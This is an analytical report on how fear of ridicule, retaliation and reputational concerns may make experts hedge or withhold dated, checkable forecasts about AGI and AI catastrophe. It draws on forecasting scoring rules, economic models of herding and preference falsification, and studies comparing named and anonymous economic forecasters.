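# Social Penalties and Public, Checkable Claims About AI Risk

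## What counts as a checkable claim about AI risk, and what could discourage one

Researchers, company heads and campaigners disagree about how soon AI will match people across most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and whether such systems could cause a catastrophe. Legislators, investors and students picking a career have little to go on except these people's public statements. Some writers on the subject suspect that those statements are a poor guide to private belief. Anyone who names a date or a probability risks ridicule, a lost grant or an angry employer, so experts may make vaguer claims or say nothing.

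Fear of social penalties could distort the public record, meaning the named, dated statements that anyone can look up. The record would make AI look safer than experts think it is if people who expect disaster hold back, and more dangerous if people who expect no disaster do. To find out whether either has happened, we need some idea of what people would have said if they weren't afraid, and in particular which claims they would have made that later facts could prove right or wrong.

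### From a warning to a checkable claim

The claim "AI could soon be dangerous" can never turn out false, because "could" allows any outcome, "soon" sets no deadline, and "dangerous" covers everything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to human extinction. To make the claim checkable, a speaker has to specify an event, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether the event took place.

The hard part is defining the event. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, published by the large forecasting website Metaculus, recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which asks whether a clairvoyant could say definitively that the event had or hadn't happened. Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a question that is hard to put to this test, since nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. The guidelines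 suggest breaking a large theme into several narrow propositions. For example, a speaker worried about dangerous AI might give a 70% probability to the claim that, before 1 January 2030, an AI system acting against its operator's instructions will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The speaker could specify that the claim counts as true if a national government publishes an investigation with that finding by the end of 2031, and as false otherwise.

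Turning a worry about AI into a checkable claim loses some of its meaning. The speaker may have had in mind a slow loss of human control that no accident report would capture, so a person who refuses to reduce the worry to a death toll is not necessarily being evasive.

Much of the best-known talk about AI risk gives a probability for an event that isn't clearly defined. People in the field quote figures for "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists such figures by name, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also notes that "doom" may mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker. If the forecast is of extinction, nobody would be alive to confirm it. People can check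 what the same theory implies about earlier and weaker systems, but critics say such predictions are lacking. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written by the founders of an AI company, accepts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists, need not produce an actual hostile superintelligence to make their case. But it argues that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems.

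Once a claim has all four parts, anyone can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the deadline passes without the incident, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. If the incident happens, it scores 0.09. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and total certainty in the wrong outcome scores 1.

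Under this rule, a forecaster gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. Her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. If she believes the chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she states 70%, 0.25 if she states 50%, and about 0.27 if she states 95%.

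Audiences rarely score forecasts this way. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* reports that the journalist David Leonhardt declared a forecast "wrong" when a law was upheld, although the forecast had given that outcome a 25% chance. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. When events each have a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, while luck on any one question shifts the gap by about nine times that much. The better forecaster would need more than 300 unrelated questions to build a lead of two standard errors, and nobody can collect that many settled questions about the arrival of AGI. An accurate 70% forecast will therefore look like a mistake three times in ten, and the forecaster will have no long record to defend it with.

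### Ways of not making one

The most common way to avoid making a checkable claim is to hedge, which means wording a claim so loosely that no outcome would refute it. (A stated probability is not hedging, even if it is 50%.) In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that high-status pundits have learned to sound bold without committing themselves, by describing a vivid scenario and leaving out the conditions, time frame and likelihood. He thought this was rational, because in a surprising world pundits have to be vague to keep the trust of like-minded followers. Readers then supply their own probabilities. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a poll by the forecasting company Good Judgment in which workshop participants gave the phrase "fair chance" values from 15% to 75%. Sherman Kent, a revered figure at the CIA, had proposed a chart that matched such phrases to numerical probabilities.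 According to Wharton, the proposal was not adopted at first because of inertia and bad incentives.

An expert can also say nothing, predict only in private, where a miss leaves no public record, or sign a group statement. The best-known group statement is a single sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it as a reason to take the danger seriously. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Endorsing such an alarming idea took some nerve, but the sentence gives no date or probability, so nothing that happens will show that any of them was wrong. It was a call for attention, and it is a poor source for working out what each signatory expected.

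Distant dates also protect forecasters' reputations, though less obviously. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked that twenty years may be about what remains of a typical forecaster's career, "bounding the reputational risk of a bold prediction" (quoted in Carrigan, 2023, *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*). Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, came close to admitting that he did this when the writer Martin Ford asked him about AGI for a book of interviews (*Chapter 3. Stuart J. Russell*). Russell said that, when pressed, he would sometimes answer that he expected it in his children's lifetime. He added that this was "me hedging a bit", because life-extension technology might stretch that span.

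Fear is not the obvious explanation for that exchange, though, because Russell had just given another reason to avoid a numerical prediction. He thought it futile because AGI depended on conceptual breakthroughs, which do not follow from bigger datasets or faster machines. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 ruled out extracting energy from atoms about sixteen hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Earlier in the interview, Russell did give a figure on the more concrete matter of self-driving cars, saying people would be lucky to have them within five years. Vague claims about AI in twenty years' time are also ordinary in that long-range forecasts in other fields tend to be vague too. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises, it found many forecasts too imprecise to judge and few with a stated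 degree of confidence.

### The penalties

A social penalty is a harm that other people impose on a speaker for making a claim. Different things provoke different kinds of penalty, so what a frightened person would do to avoid a penalty depends on its kind.

Being thought a crank depends on the content of a claim, however carefully the speaker words it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a scientist at a leading AI company calls "singularity" a good word "though it is mocked". *Gatekeeping* (2026) describes a more extreme case, cold fusion, the disputed 1989 claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature. By 1994 the topic had such pariah status that colleagues of Francesco Scaramuzzi, a physicist in Rome who still worked on it, "did not hear what he was saying", so a precise forecast would not have helped him.

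Being wrong in public is the only penalty that falls hardest on checkable claims and gives speakers a special reason to be vague. Even so, vagueness protects them only partly. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Neither remark, as quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, refers to a particular forecast whose date had passed. Russell protested to the same reporter that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Opinion swung back within months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes many experts in early 2026 suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

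The two officials' remarks were also a political attack. Someone in power who dislikes the policy a speaker supports can make such an attack even when the speaker's forecasts are sound. An employer or funder can retaliate by taking away a job, a promotion or a grant, and may do so because the person embarrassed the institution. Harassment, meaning threats and sustained personal abuse, can come from strangers and reach people at home. Someone who fears any of these gains little by making a forecast's date vaguer, and is better protected by staying silent or expressing a milder opinion.

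People who doubt AI risk also face social penalties. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists insults that sceptics have aimed at those who warn of the risk, including "fearmongers", "paranoid" and "AI weenies". It also calls the more extreme sceptics "deniers", compares industry's assurances to those of tobacco companies, and repeats a proposal by the risk researcher Seth Baum to "create reputation costs" for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence. Yampolskiy insists that self-described sceptics are smart and ethical, but a young researcher with doubts could still read the paper and decide to keep them to herself.

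### Two early statements of the problem

Critch and Krueger (2020) suggested that such pressures might distort what the world knows about AI risk. Their research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, lists "discourse impairment" among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely, along with reckless development races. They described four ways it could happen. Too many false alarms could make the whole subject seem inflammatory. The subject could become partisan, as climate change has in the United States. Researchers could come to see their own findings as too dangerous to share. The association with science fiction could keep people from taking the subject seriously. As a precaution, they wanted someone to monitor whether AI researchers "feel comfortable honestly expressing" their views to one another and to the public.

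All of this was conjecture. Critch and Krueger had no data on AI researchers and relied on studies of climate scientists. They are also more sceptical of the fear hypothesis in their preface than the later passage suggests. The preface gives four possible reasons why technical papers at the time hardly discussed existential risk, and only one of them, the deterrent effect of sensational media stories, is a social penalty. The others are that the problem is too big for any single researcher, that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harms of their work, and that authors find it easier to explain safety research through present-day examples.

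Yampolskiy recorded the second early statement, under the name "Keep it Quiet", in his catalogue of objections to work on AI risk. Its proponents hold that public talk of danger could lose the field its funding, bring in regulation and set off another AI "winter", a collapse of interest and money. Some also worry about the field's reputation. The entry is a few sentences long and names no proponents, and its author is a committed partisan, so it shows that the argument circulated but not how many people acted on it. In the one incident the paper describes, several researchers published a study of deliberately malevolent AI, and senior colleagues then contacted them to express concern about what it might do to AI funding. The paper also lists, in a single line left for later analysis, the objection that one does not want to anger important AI researchers because they might retaliate.

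A person who dreads retaliation fears for herself, while someone who follows "Keep it Quiet" may be entirely safe and still say nothing, for the sake of the field. Some physicists have held back for the same reason. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) surveyed experts on whether technology could ever trigger a collapse of the vacuum that would destroy everything in its path. Some declined to answer because the media might twist the results into a scare about current experiments, and the researchers speculate that others lowered their estimates, probably without noticing. Anonymity would not remove this concern, since the backlash would hit high-energy physics no matter who had spoken.

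### Other reasons for silence, and how to tell them apart

Many experts have no particular date for AGI in mind. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates of the time until AGI shortened in early 2025, lengthened later that year and shortened again in early 2026, and someone who followed those changes may sincerely decline to name a year. Many AI researchers work on narrow technical problems and have given the question little thought. Others have signed confidentiality agreements or work under company rules about public statements.

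People may also withhold a claim for tactical reasons. A campaigner who believes in a short timeline, meaning an early date for a stated level of AI ability, may leave it out of a speech to legislators because they think a milder message will persuade more of them. Whether it does is disputed. Others fear that loud predictions of imminent AGI will make companies and governments hurry to build it first. The AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that this has already happened, and that such talk made governments covet the technology.

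A gap between what the same people say privately and publicly is the best single piece of evidence, because it rules out ignorance and indifference as explanations. The gap alone does not establish fear, since contracts, tactics and worry about a race would all produce it too. Adding a third setting, in which people make the claim publicly but anonymously, helps separate these explanations.

| Reason for silence | To trusted colleagues | In public, without a name | In public, with a name |
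|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a personal penalty | Definite view | Definite view | Vague, milder or silent |
| Real uncertainty | Wide range | Same wide range | Same wide range |
| Lack of interest | No worked-out view | No worked-out view | No worked-out view |
| Contract | Guarded | Mostly silent | Silent until the contract ends |
| Tactical caution | Definite view | Softened | Softened |
| Fear of speeding up a race | Definite view | Silent, or a number without reasons | Silent, or a number without reasons |

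Anonymity should make the most difference when people hold back out of fear for themselves. In practice, this pattern will be hard to see clearly, because anonymity also makes a broken contract harder to trace, and one person can have three of these motives at once. Comparing anonymous and public statements also requires following the same people, because those who agree to an anonymous interview may differ from those who give speeches.

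What people say in private is not always what they believe either. Social scientists speak of preference falsification when people publicly state a view they do not hold in private, and of reputational herding when forecasters move towards the consensus to avoid looking incompetent. Either can happen among friends. An engineer whose friends all expect AGI within five years may find it easier to agree with them over dinner than to admit expecting it to take thirty.

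## Models of how concern for reputation changes what forecasters say

Economists have modelled people in positions like that engineer's since the 1980s, though they were writing about fund managers, stock analysts, policy advisers and the subjects of dictators. Their models make different assumptions about who rewards the speaker and for what. Depending on those assumptions, concern for reputation can pull public forecasts towards the consensus, push them away from it, or make them almost uninformative.

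### When it pays to speak

A researcher is deciding whether to announce that an event will happen by a certain date. She gains G in credit if it happens and loses L if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected gain from announcing is *p*G − (1 − *p*)L, which is positive only if *p* exceeds L/(L + G). If L is three times G, the threshold is 75%. A researcher who believes the probability is 40% would then expect to lose 1.4G by announcing, so she stays silent.

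She won't publicly predict that the event won't happen, either. She gives that a 60% chance, and if a wrong reassurance is penalized as heavily as a wrong warning, she needs 75% before she will say it. Everyone who puts the chance of the event between 25% and 75% therefore keeps quiet, and the public record contains only people who are confident one way or the other. This gap is bad if the event is a catastrophe, because a 40% chance of one is a strong reason to act. If wrong reassurances are penalized less, so that L equals G for them, the threshold for reassurance drops to 50%. She will then say publicly that the event won't happen, while privately giving it a 40% chance.

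Stating "40%" would protect her under the Brier score, but not with an audience that rounds every probability to a yes or a no.

Some penalties, such as ridicule, arrive as soon as a forecaster speaks, whether or not she turns out to be right. If ridicule adds a penalty of *c*, the threshold rises to (L + *c*)/(L + G). With L still three times G, the threshold is 87.5% if *c* is half of G and 100% if *c* equals G, at which point even a forecaster who is certain gains nothing by speaking. Forecasts of extinction have a 100% threshold even without ridicule, because G is zero if nobody survives to give credit. People do make such forecasts in public, so they must get something else from speaking, such as attention now, a chance of preventing the disaster, or the relief of saying what they think.

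What the public record looks like depends on how many people speak on each side. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers have short timelines and 60 do not. If 10% of the 40 speak and 5% of the 60 do, four of the seven public claims are for short timelines, or 57%, although only 40% of researchers believe in them. A penalty on short timelines could then do any of several things:

| Situation | Short-timeline speakers (of 40) | Other speakers (of 60) | Short timelines as a share of public claims |
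|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Penalty cuts the short-timeline rate to 5% | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Penalty cuts the short-timeline rate to 2.5% | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Penalty halves the other group's rate instead | 4 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Penalty halves both rates | 2 | 1.5 | 57% |

In the second row, the penalty happens to make the record accurate. In the last row, it silences half of all speakers but leaves the proportions unchanged. So proof that people with short timelines suffer for saying so would not show that the record understates their share. We would need to know how often each group speaks to show that. The example also counts each speaker once, but in practice a few people with podcasts make a large share of the claims.

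### Hidden opinions and sudden shifts

The rates of speaking can also change very fast. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even their leaders. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged Iran stable and the Shah very secure, sixteen months before he went into exile. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Kuran attributed the surprise to preference falsification. Many Iranians wanted change but hid it, which misled the government, foreign observers and other Iranians.

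In his model, each person weighs reputation and integrity when choosing which of two sides to support in public. Reputation means the rewards and punishments from other people, which favour a side more as more people support it. Integrity matters because stating a view one doesn't hold is uncomfortable, and more so the further it lies from one's real opinion. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is too small to matter. A person joins the opposition once she expects enough others to support it that the discomfort of pretending outweighs the harm to her reputation from stopping. Those who dislike the regime most need the fewest others, and each person who joins makes it easier for the next.

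One of Kuran's diagrams shows a society with no public opposition and a tipping point at 50%. If people come to expect that 40% will oppose the government, fewer than 40% find it worth joining, expectations fall, and the movement dies out. If they expect 55%, more than 55% join, and support climbs to 80%. In another diagram, the opposition has become somewhat better at rewarding its supporters. The tipping point is now 20%, and beyond it support grows to 100%. In a third society, private opinions are milder, and no change in expectations, however large, could start a revolution. Public opposition is zero in all three societies, so they look the same from outside.

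When people misstate their views to avoid social penalties (preference falsification), most members of a group can misjudge what most members believe (pluralistic ignorance). AI researchers' silence could hide widespread alarm, widespread doubt, or little of either, and nobody can tell which from the public record. A list of respected signatories, like the one under the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, could in theory change what people say publicly, because it shows each reader how many others will endorse the claim openly. The model alone is no reason to assume that the list had this effect.

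Kuran also described how, once a revolution has won, it becomes prudent to exaggerate one's part in it, and many people date their loss of faith in the old order earlier than it happened. For the same reason, a researcher's recollection that she was always worried about AI, or always thought the worry overblown, is weak evidence of what she believed at the time. A dated message to a friend would be much better evidence.

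The model fits close-knit groups, such as a company team or a circle of safety researchers, better than it fits the field as a whole, because standing in these groups depends on agreeing with colleagues. Kuran assumed that people who support neither side get no reputational reward, but an AI researcher can hold an intermediate view, or ignore the subject and be well regarded for work on computer vision. A famous researcher may also believe that her own statement will change policy, which gives her a reason to speak that Kuran's citizens lack. Finally, a forecast, such as AGI by 2030, can turn out to be wrong, unlike the preferences Kuran modelled.

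### Looking competent

A person who expects events to test her forecast has to think about how she will look afterwards. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. Copying wastes information from society's point of view, but it can be rational for managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market.

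In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. A smart manager receives private evidence about whether the investment will pay off, while a dumb one receives noise. Employers see both decisions and then the result, and revise their opinion of each manager's ability. The managers care only about that opinion. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. If the second manager disagrees with the first, both therefore look more likely to be dumb, while a shared failure hurts a manager's reputation less than failing alone.

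Ten years later, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding does not require this extra assumption. To illustrate their argument with numbers, suppose that Ana and then Ben report whether their private evidence suggests that an AI system will pass a certain test this year. Based on public evidence, the chance is 60%. Half of all forecasters are smart, and a smart forecaster's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. Ana's evidence points to yes, and she reports it. Ben's points to no. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so Ben puts the chance at 60%.

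If the audience takes reports at face value, Ben does better to lie and say yes. If he truthfully reports a no, he can expect the audience to end up giving him a 42% chance of being smart, compared with 48% if he reports a yes. An audience that understands his position learns nothing from his report, while a careless one thinks it has independent evidence from two people when it has evidence from only one.

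If the public evidence had been at exactly 50%, Ben would have been indifferent between the two reports. For symmetrical set-ups like this one, Scharfstein and Stein considered only that case, so they had to assume that smart people err together to break the indifference. Away from 50%, herding appears without that assumption, and Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that it is certain to start if the line of forecasters is long enough.

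Forecasts can also bunch together when nobody is worried about reputation, which economists call statistical herding. If someone had asked Ben for his best guess, he would have sincerely said yes, because he put the probability at 60%, partly on the basis of Ana's evidence. When several AI researchers shorten their timelines within a few months of one another, they may be protecting their reputations, or they may have learned something from each other. Making their forecasts anonymous would remove only the concern for reputation.

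Fear of looking incompetent may not affect everyone equally. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* modelled decision makers who herd less when they already have a high reputation, because it gives them confidence in their own evidence and protects them if things turn out badly. If so, a Nobel laureate would be more willing than a doctoral student to make an unusual forecast about AI. The most visible outliers would then be famous people, and young people's views would be the hardest to find in the public record.

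### The pull of the consensus and the push away from it

Forecasts of AGI usually name a year, and forecasters can move that year a little or a lot from what they believe. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combined two theories that Ottaviani and Sørensen had developed about professional economic forecasters. In one, forecasters want to appear well informed. In the other, they compete for a prize that goes only to the most accurate.

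Suppose the consensus date for AGI is 2040, a researcher's private evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 2035. An audience that assumes she is honest can infer from this forecast that her private evidence pointed to 2030. But she expects AGI in 2035, so she expects that evidence to turn out five years off. She would look better informed if the audience thought her evidence pointed to 2035. To give that impression, she has to forecast the middle of 2037, halfway between 2035 and 2040. She moves her forecast towards the consensus only to seem more accurate than she is, even though nobody is pressing her to agree.

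A shrewd audience will recognize the shading and adjust for it, so it no longer works. According to Marinovic and colleagues, the forecaster can then credibly convey the direction in which her private evidence points, but not how far. She can say that AGI will come sooner than most people think, but the audience will believe little beyond that. So the wish to look well informed is enough to produce vague forecasts, even from someone with a precise opinion and no fear of ridicule. Marinovic and colleagues note the irony that analysts' desire to be seen as good forecasters makes them poor ones. They also repeat a report in *The Economist* that a sample of London garbage men had forecast key economic variables surprisingly well.

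A contest has the opposite effect. Many forecasters enter, and only the most accurate share the prize. A forecast near the consensus is more likely to be right, but a winner there would split the prize with more people. If all her rivals reported honestly, the researcher in the example would do best to forecast 2030, ignoring the public evidence. But her rivals will reason the same way, and as their forecasts spread out, she gains less by moving away from the consensus. Solving the equations for this example gives a forecast of late 2033, a little over a year earlier than she believes. Someone whose private evidence pointed to 2050 would exaggerate by the same amount in the other direction, so a contest makes public forecasts more extreme on both sides without changing their average.

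When both motives are at work, the result depends on their relative strength, and honest forecasting happens only if they exactly balance.

Both theories assume that the outcome is known in time to affect forecasters' rewards. That is reasonable for economic forecasters, who predict growth and inflation over short periods and sometimes build successful careers on it. Alan Greenspan, for example, ran a forecasting firm for most of his career before he chaired the Federal Reserve. AI researchers make their names with papers and systems, and most forecast only as a sideline. Their claims about next year's coding tools resemble economic forecasts, but few people will go back to check a claim about AGI in 2045, so any reward or penalty for it comes now. Colleagues may judge the claim by how far it is from their own expectations, and a journalist may judge it by how striking it is. When people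 compete for attention and are rewarded before the answer is known, they have even more reason to exaggerate than in the model's contest, because there is no penalty for a wild guess.

Forecasters should also feel less pressure to follow the consensus when it is uncertain, as Ben's indifference at 50% illustrates. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) tested this in a laboratory and found that people were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, although some of their behaviour did not match standard theory. The arrival date of AGI is very uncertain, so there is reason to expect less herding in forecasts of it than in forecasts of next quarter's inflation.

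### Looking unbiased

An expert who is sure of her competence may still worry that people will misread her motives. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. In Morris's model, an adviser privately sees evidence about whether the world is in state 0 or state 1 and reports to a decision maker. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always pushes for the action that suits state 1. The decision maker doesn't know which kind he has. He acts on the report, learns the true state, updates his opinion of the adviser, and consults her again on a new question.

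To apply the model to AI, let state 1 be "this system is dangerous" and let the decision maker be a legislator who suspects some experts of wanting regulation whatever the evidence. Suppose half of the experts are biased and always warn, while the other half honestly report evidence that is right three times in four. When an expert warns and the danger turns out to be real, the legislator's confidence that the expert is honest still falls, from 50% to 43%. If the warning was a false alarm, it falls to 20%. An expert who says there is no danger looks certain to be honest even if disaster follows, because a biased expert would never have said it.

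The honest expert in Morris's model wants only good decisions, now and later, and needs credibility to bring about the later ones. She therefore has a reason to withhold a true warning that would reduce her credibility. If she cares enough about being believed next time, honest experts say "no danger" so often that saying it carries no information, biased experts gain little by warning, and the legislator does best to ignore everybody. A researcher who softens a forecast to protect her future influence is also avoiding a social penalty, the loss of her listeners' trust, even if she calls it tactics.

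The effect of reputation on a forecast depends on which bias the audience suspects. Some readers think company staff talk up AGI to attract investors, which gives an honest employee with a short timeline reason to hold back. Others think the industry plays down its dangers, which gives an honest employee reason to withhold reassuring evidence. Morris considered an audience that suspects both biases. With such an audience, honest advisers can tell the truth if they have only two messages to choose from, but with more choices their reports cluster in the middle. Forecasters can name any year for AGI, so clustering is more likely.

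A decision maker who fully understands the game loses information, but his beliefs remain unbiased on average because he knows how much to discount a reassurance. People who read the public record rarely know this. A student who counts warnings and reassurances at face value will be too calm if experts withhold warnings, and too alarmed if they withhold reassurance.

Morris was developing an informal argument by the economist Glenn Loury that the people most loyal to a community's values usually care most about staying in good standing with it. If the community shuns people who say a certain thing, loyal members stop saying it, and those who still say it probably are less loyal. Something similar could happen to forecasts of AI catastrophe. If careful researchers avoid making them for fear of sounding like cranks, a larger share of the people still making them will be cranks, and the audience's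 prejudice will become more accurate. Dismissing AI risk could get a bad name in the same way among people who work on safety.

Removing concern for reputation would not necessarily make everyone better off. The risk of exposure makes biased advisers tone down their advice, and what advisers say helps listeners work out who is biased. Morris found that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. The problem disappears if the adviser can later prove what evidence she saw. A researcher with a reproducible test result is fairly safe, but one with a hunch, based on years of experience, that AGI is ten years away has no comparable proof. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take offensive positions for the sake of their reputation, so a blunt public statement may not be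 sincere.

### More than one audience

Each of these models has a single audience, or at most two camps. An AI researcher may answer to a university department, an employer, a legislative committee and a large online following, and these audiences want different things from her.

The consensus that influences a forecast varies by setting. Suppose a researcher expects AGI in 2035. The wish to look well informed would move her stated forecast earlier in a company team that expects AGI in 2029, and later in a department that expects it in 2050. Academic referees mostly judge competence, so researchers facing them are comparable to the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model. Legislators worry about hidden agendas, as in Morris's model, and competition for followers looks most like a forecasting contest. The same person could therefore be too cautious in a journal and too bold on a podcast.

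Anything she says in public can reach all of these people at once, so she can't adjust her forecast to suit each of them. She can say nothing, or use a phrase like "sooner than many expect", which the team and the department will each take to mean different dates. Having several audiences therefore gives her another reason to hedge, besides any fear of being wrong.

Concern for reputation can push public forecasts toward the consensus or away from it, and theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger. Marinovic and colleagues discuss testing this by comparing surveys that publish forecasters' names with surveys that don't. Anonymity removes both the fear of standing out and the reward for it. If named forecasts are closer to the consensus than anonymous ones, caution has the stronger effect in that profession, and if they are further from it, competition for attention does.

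## Named and anonymous forecasters compared in economics, central banking and climate science

Economic forecasting allows something close to that test. American magazines and newspapers print economists' forecasts beside their names, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, collects similar forecasts and identifies each forecaster only by a code.

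### Publicity and bold forecasts

Owen Lamont, an economist who had worked for a forecasting firm, studied a survey that published forecasters' names. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes his data, *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, in which 118 economists and 15 econometric models predicted the next year's output, unemployment and inflation. Lamont measured how far each forecast was from the average of the others. He reasoned that if forecasters were rewarded only for accuracy, their age should not affect this distance. But their forecasts of economic growth were a further 0.22 percentage points from the average for every ten years of experience, which is a lot when growth is often only 2% or 3%. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) reports that forecasts far from the average were generally less accurate,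 so established forecasters did worse than beginners.

Tom Stark repeated Lamont's test on the anonymous survey in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), and his results contradicted Lamont's. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, also contradicted Lamont, using a *Wall Street Journal* panel that prints every economist's name and employer. An economist with ten years on that panel forecast interest rates about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average than a newcomer did. Since the results from two named surveys conflict on the effect of age, Stark's result can't be attributed to economists showing off less when their names are hidden. Stark pointed to a difference in method between his survey and Lamont's.

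In both named surveys, forecasters whose firms carried their own names were bolder. In the *Wall Street Journal* panel, their interest-rate forecasts were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than those of other economists, while bank economists stayed closer to it. In Lamont's data, boldness rose sharply among the 11 people who founded such firms and changed little among forecasters who stayed with one employer. "When you own your own firm, you just want publicity more," Lamont told *The University of Chicago Magazine*.

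Publicity may not be the only reason. Mitchell and Pearce mention a study of another survey, the Livingston survey, whose data don't identify respondents by name. Forecasters' distance from the consensus on unemployment still varied with the industry that employed them. An economist who has already sent clients a bold forecast may give the same number to an anonymous survey. Or bold people may prefer to work for themselves. When Mitchell and Pearce allowed for each economist's usual level of boldness, the differences between industries were no longer statistically significant. But few economists had changed industry, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

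The media may also seek out people who are already bold. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the political experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident and less accurate than their obscure colleagues. He had promised his 284 experts anonymity, so the famous ones weren't trying to impress the public when they gave him their forecasts. If AI is similar, the best-known people on both sides will be more extreme than the field, and asking them again in confidence won't make their estimates more moderate. Lamont's founders are better evidence that needing publicity changes what a person says, but there were only 11 of them.

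### What a young stock analyst risks

An economist with a consultancy to promote wants to be noticed, but a junior stock analyst with a boss to satisfy seems to face the opposite incentive. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts of company earnings. The same was true of bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy.

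Young analysts behaved as if they knew this. They stayed closer to the consensus than senior analysts did, were less likely to issue timely forecasts, and revised their forecasts more often. Waiting to hear what others think would produce all three habits, but so would sincerely believing that older colleagues know better. The dismissals make fear of being dismissed a plausible explanation.

The penalty also depended on the direction of the forecast. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to make better career moves than equally accurate colleagues. When an analyst's own firm had underwritten a company's shares (helped sell them to investors), accuracy mattered less to the analyst's career and optimism mattered more. Brokerages apparently tolerated unusual forecasts that were good for business.

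An AI company that promoted people for forecasts that suited its business could skew its employees' public statements in the same way, without threatening anybody. The analyst studies can't show how large such a skew would be, because they have no private forecasts to compare with the published ones.

### Federal Reserve meetings before and after 1993

At the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, we can compare what the same people said when they thought they were speaking in private with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it. The Fed's interest rates are set by its Federal Open Market Committee, whose 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the 12 presidents of regional banks. Only 12 members vote at any one time. Members often disagree about how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down, but the committee usually appears united in public.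 The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes this to the committee's internal dynamics and the unique power of its chair.

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chairman, to compare what members said with how they voted. Voting members objected to his proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time in discussion, but cast a dissenting vote only 7.5% of the time. These are corrected figures; the article originally reported 28% for spoken objections. The corrected rates amount to about 86 spoken objections and 55 dissenting votes, so at least 31 objections never became votes. Members without a vote objected more often, 19.3% of the time, but this may have little to do with voting, since they were all regional presidents, while the voting members included all the governors.

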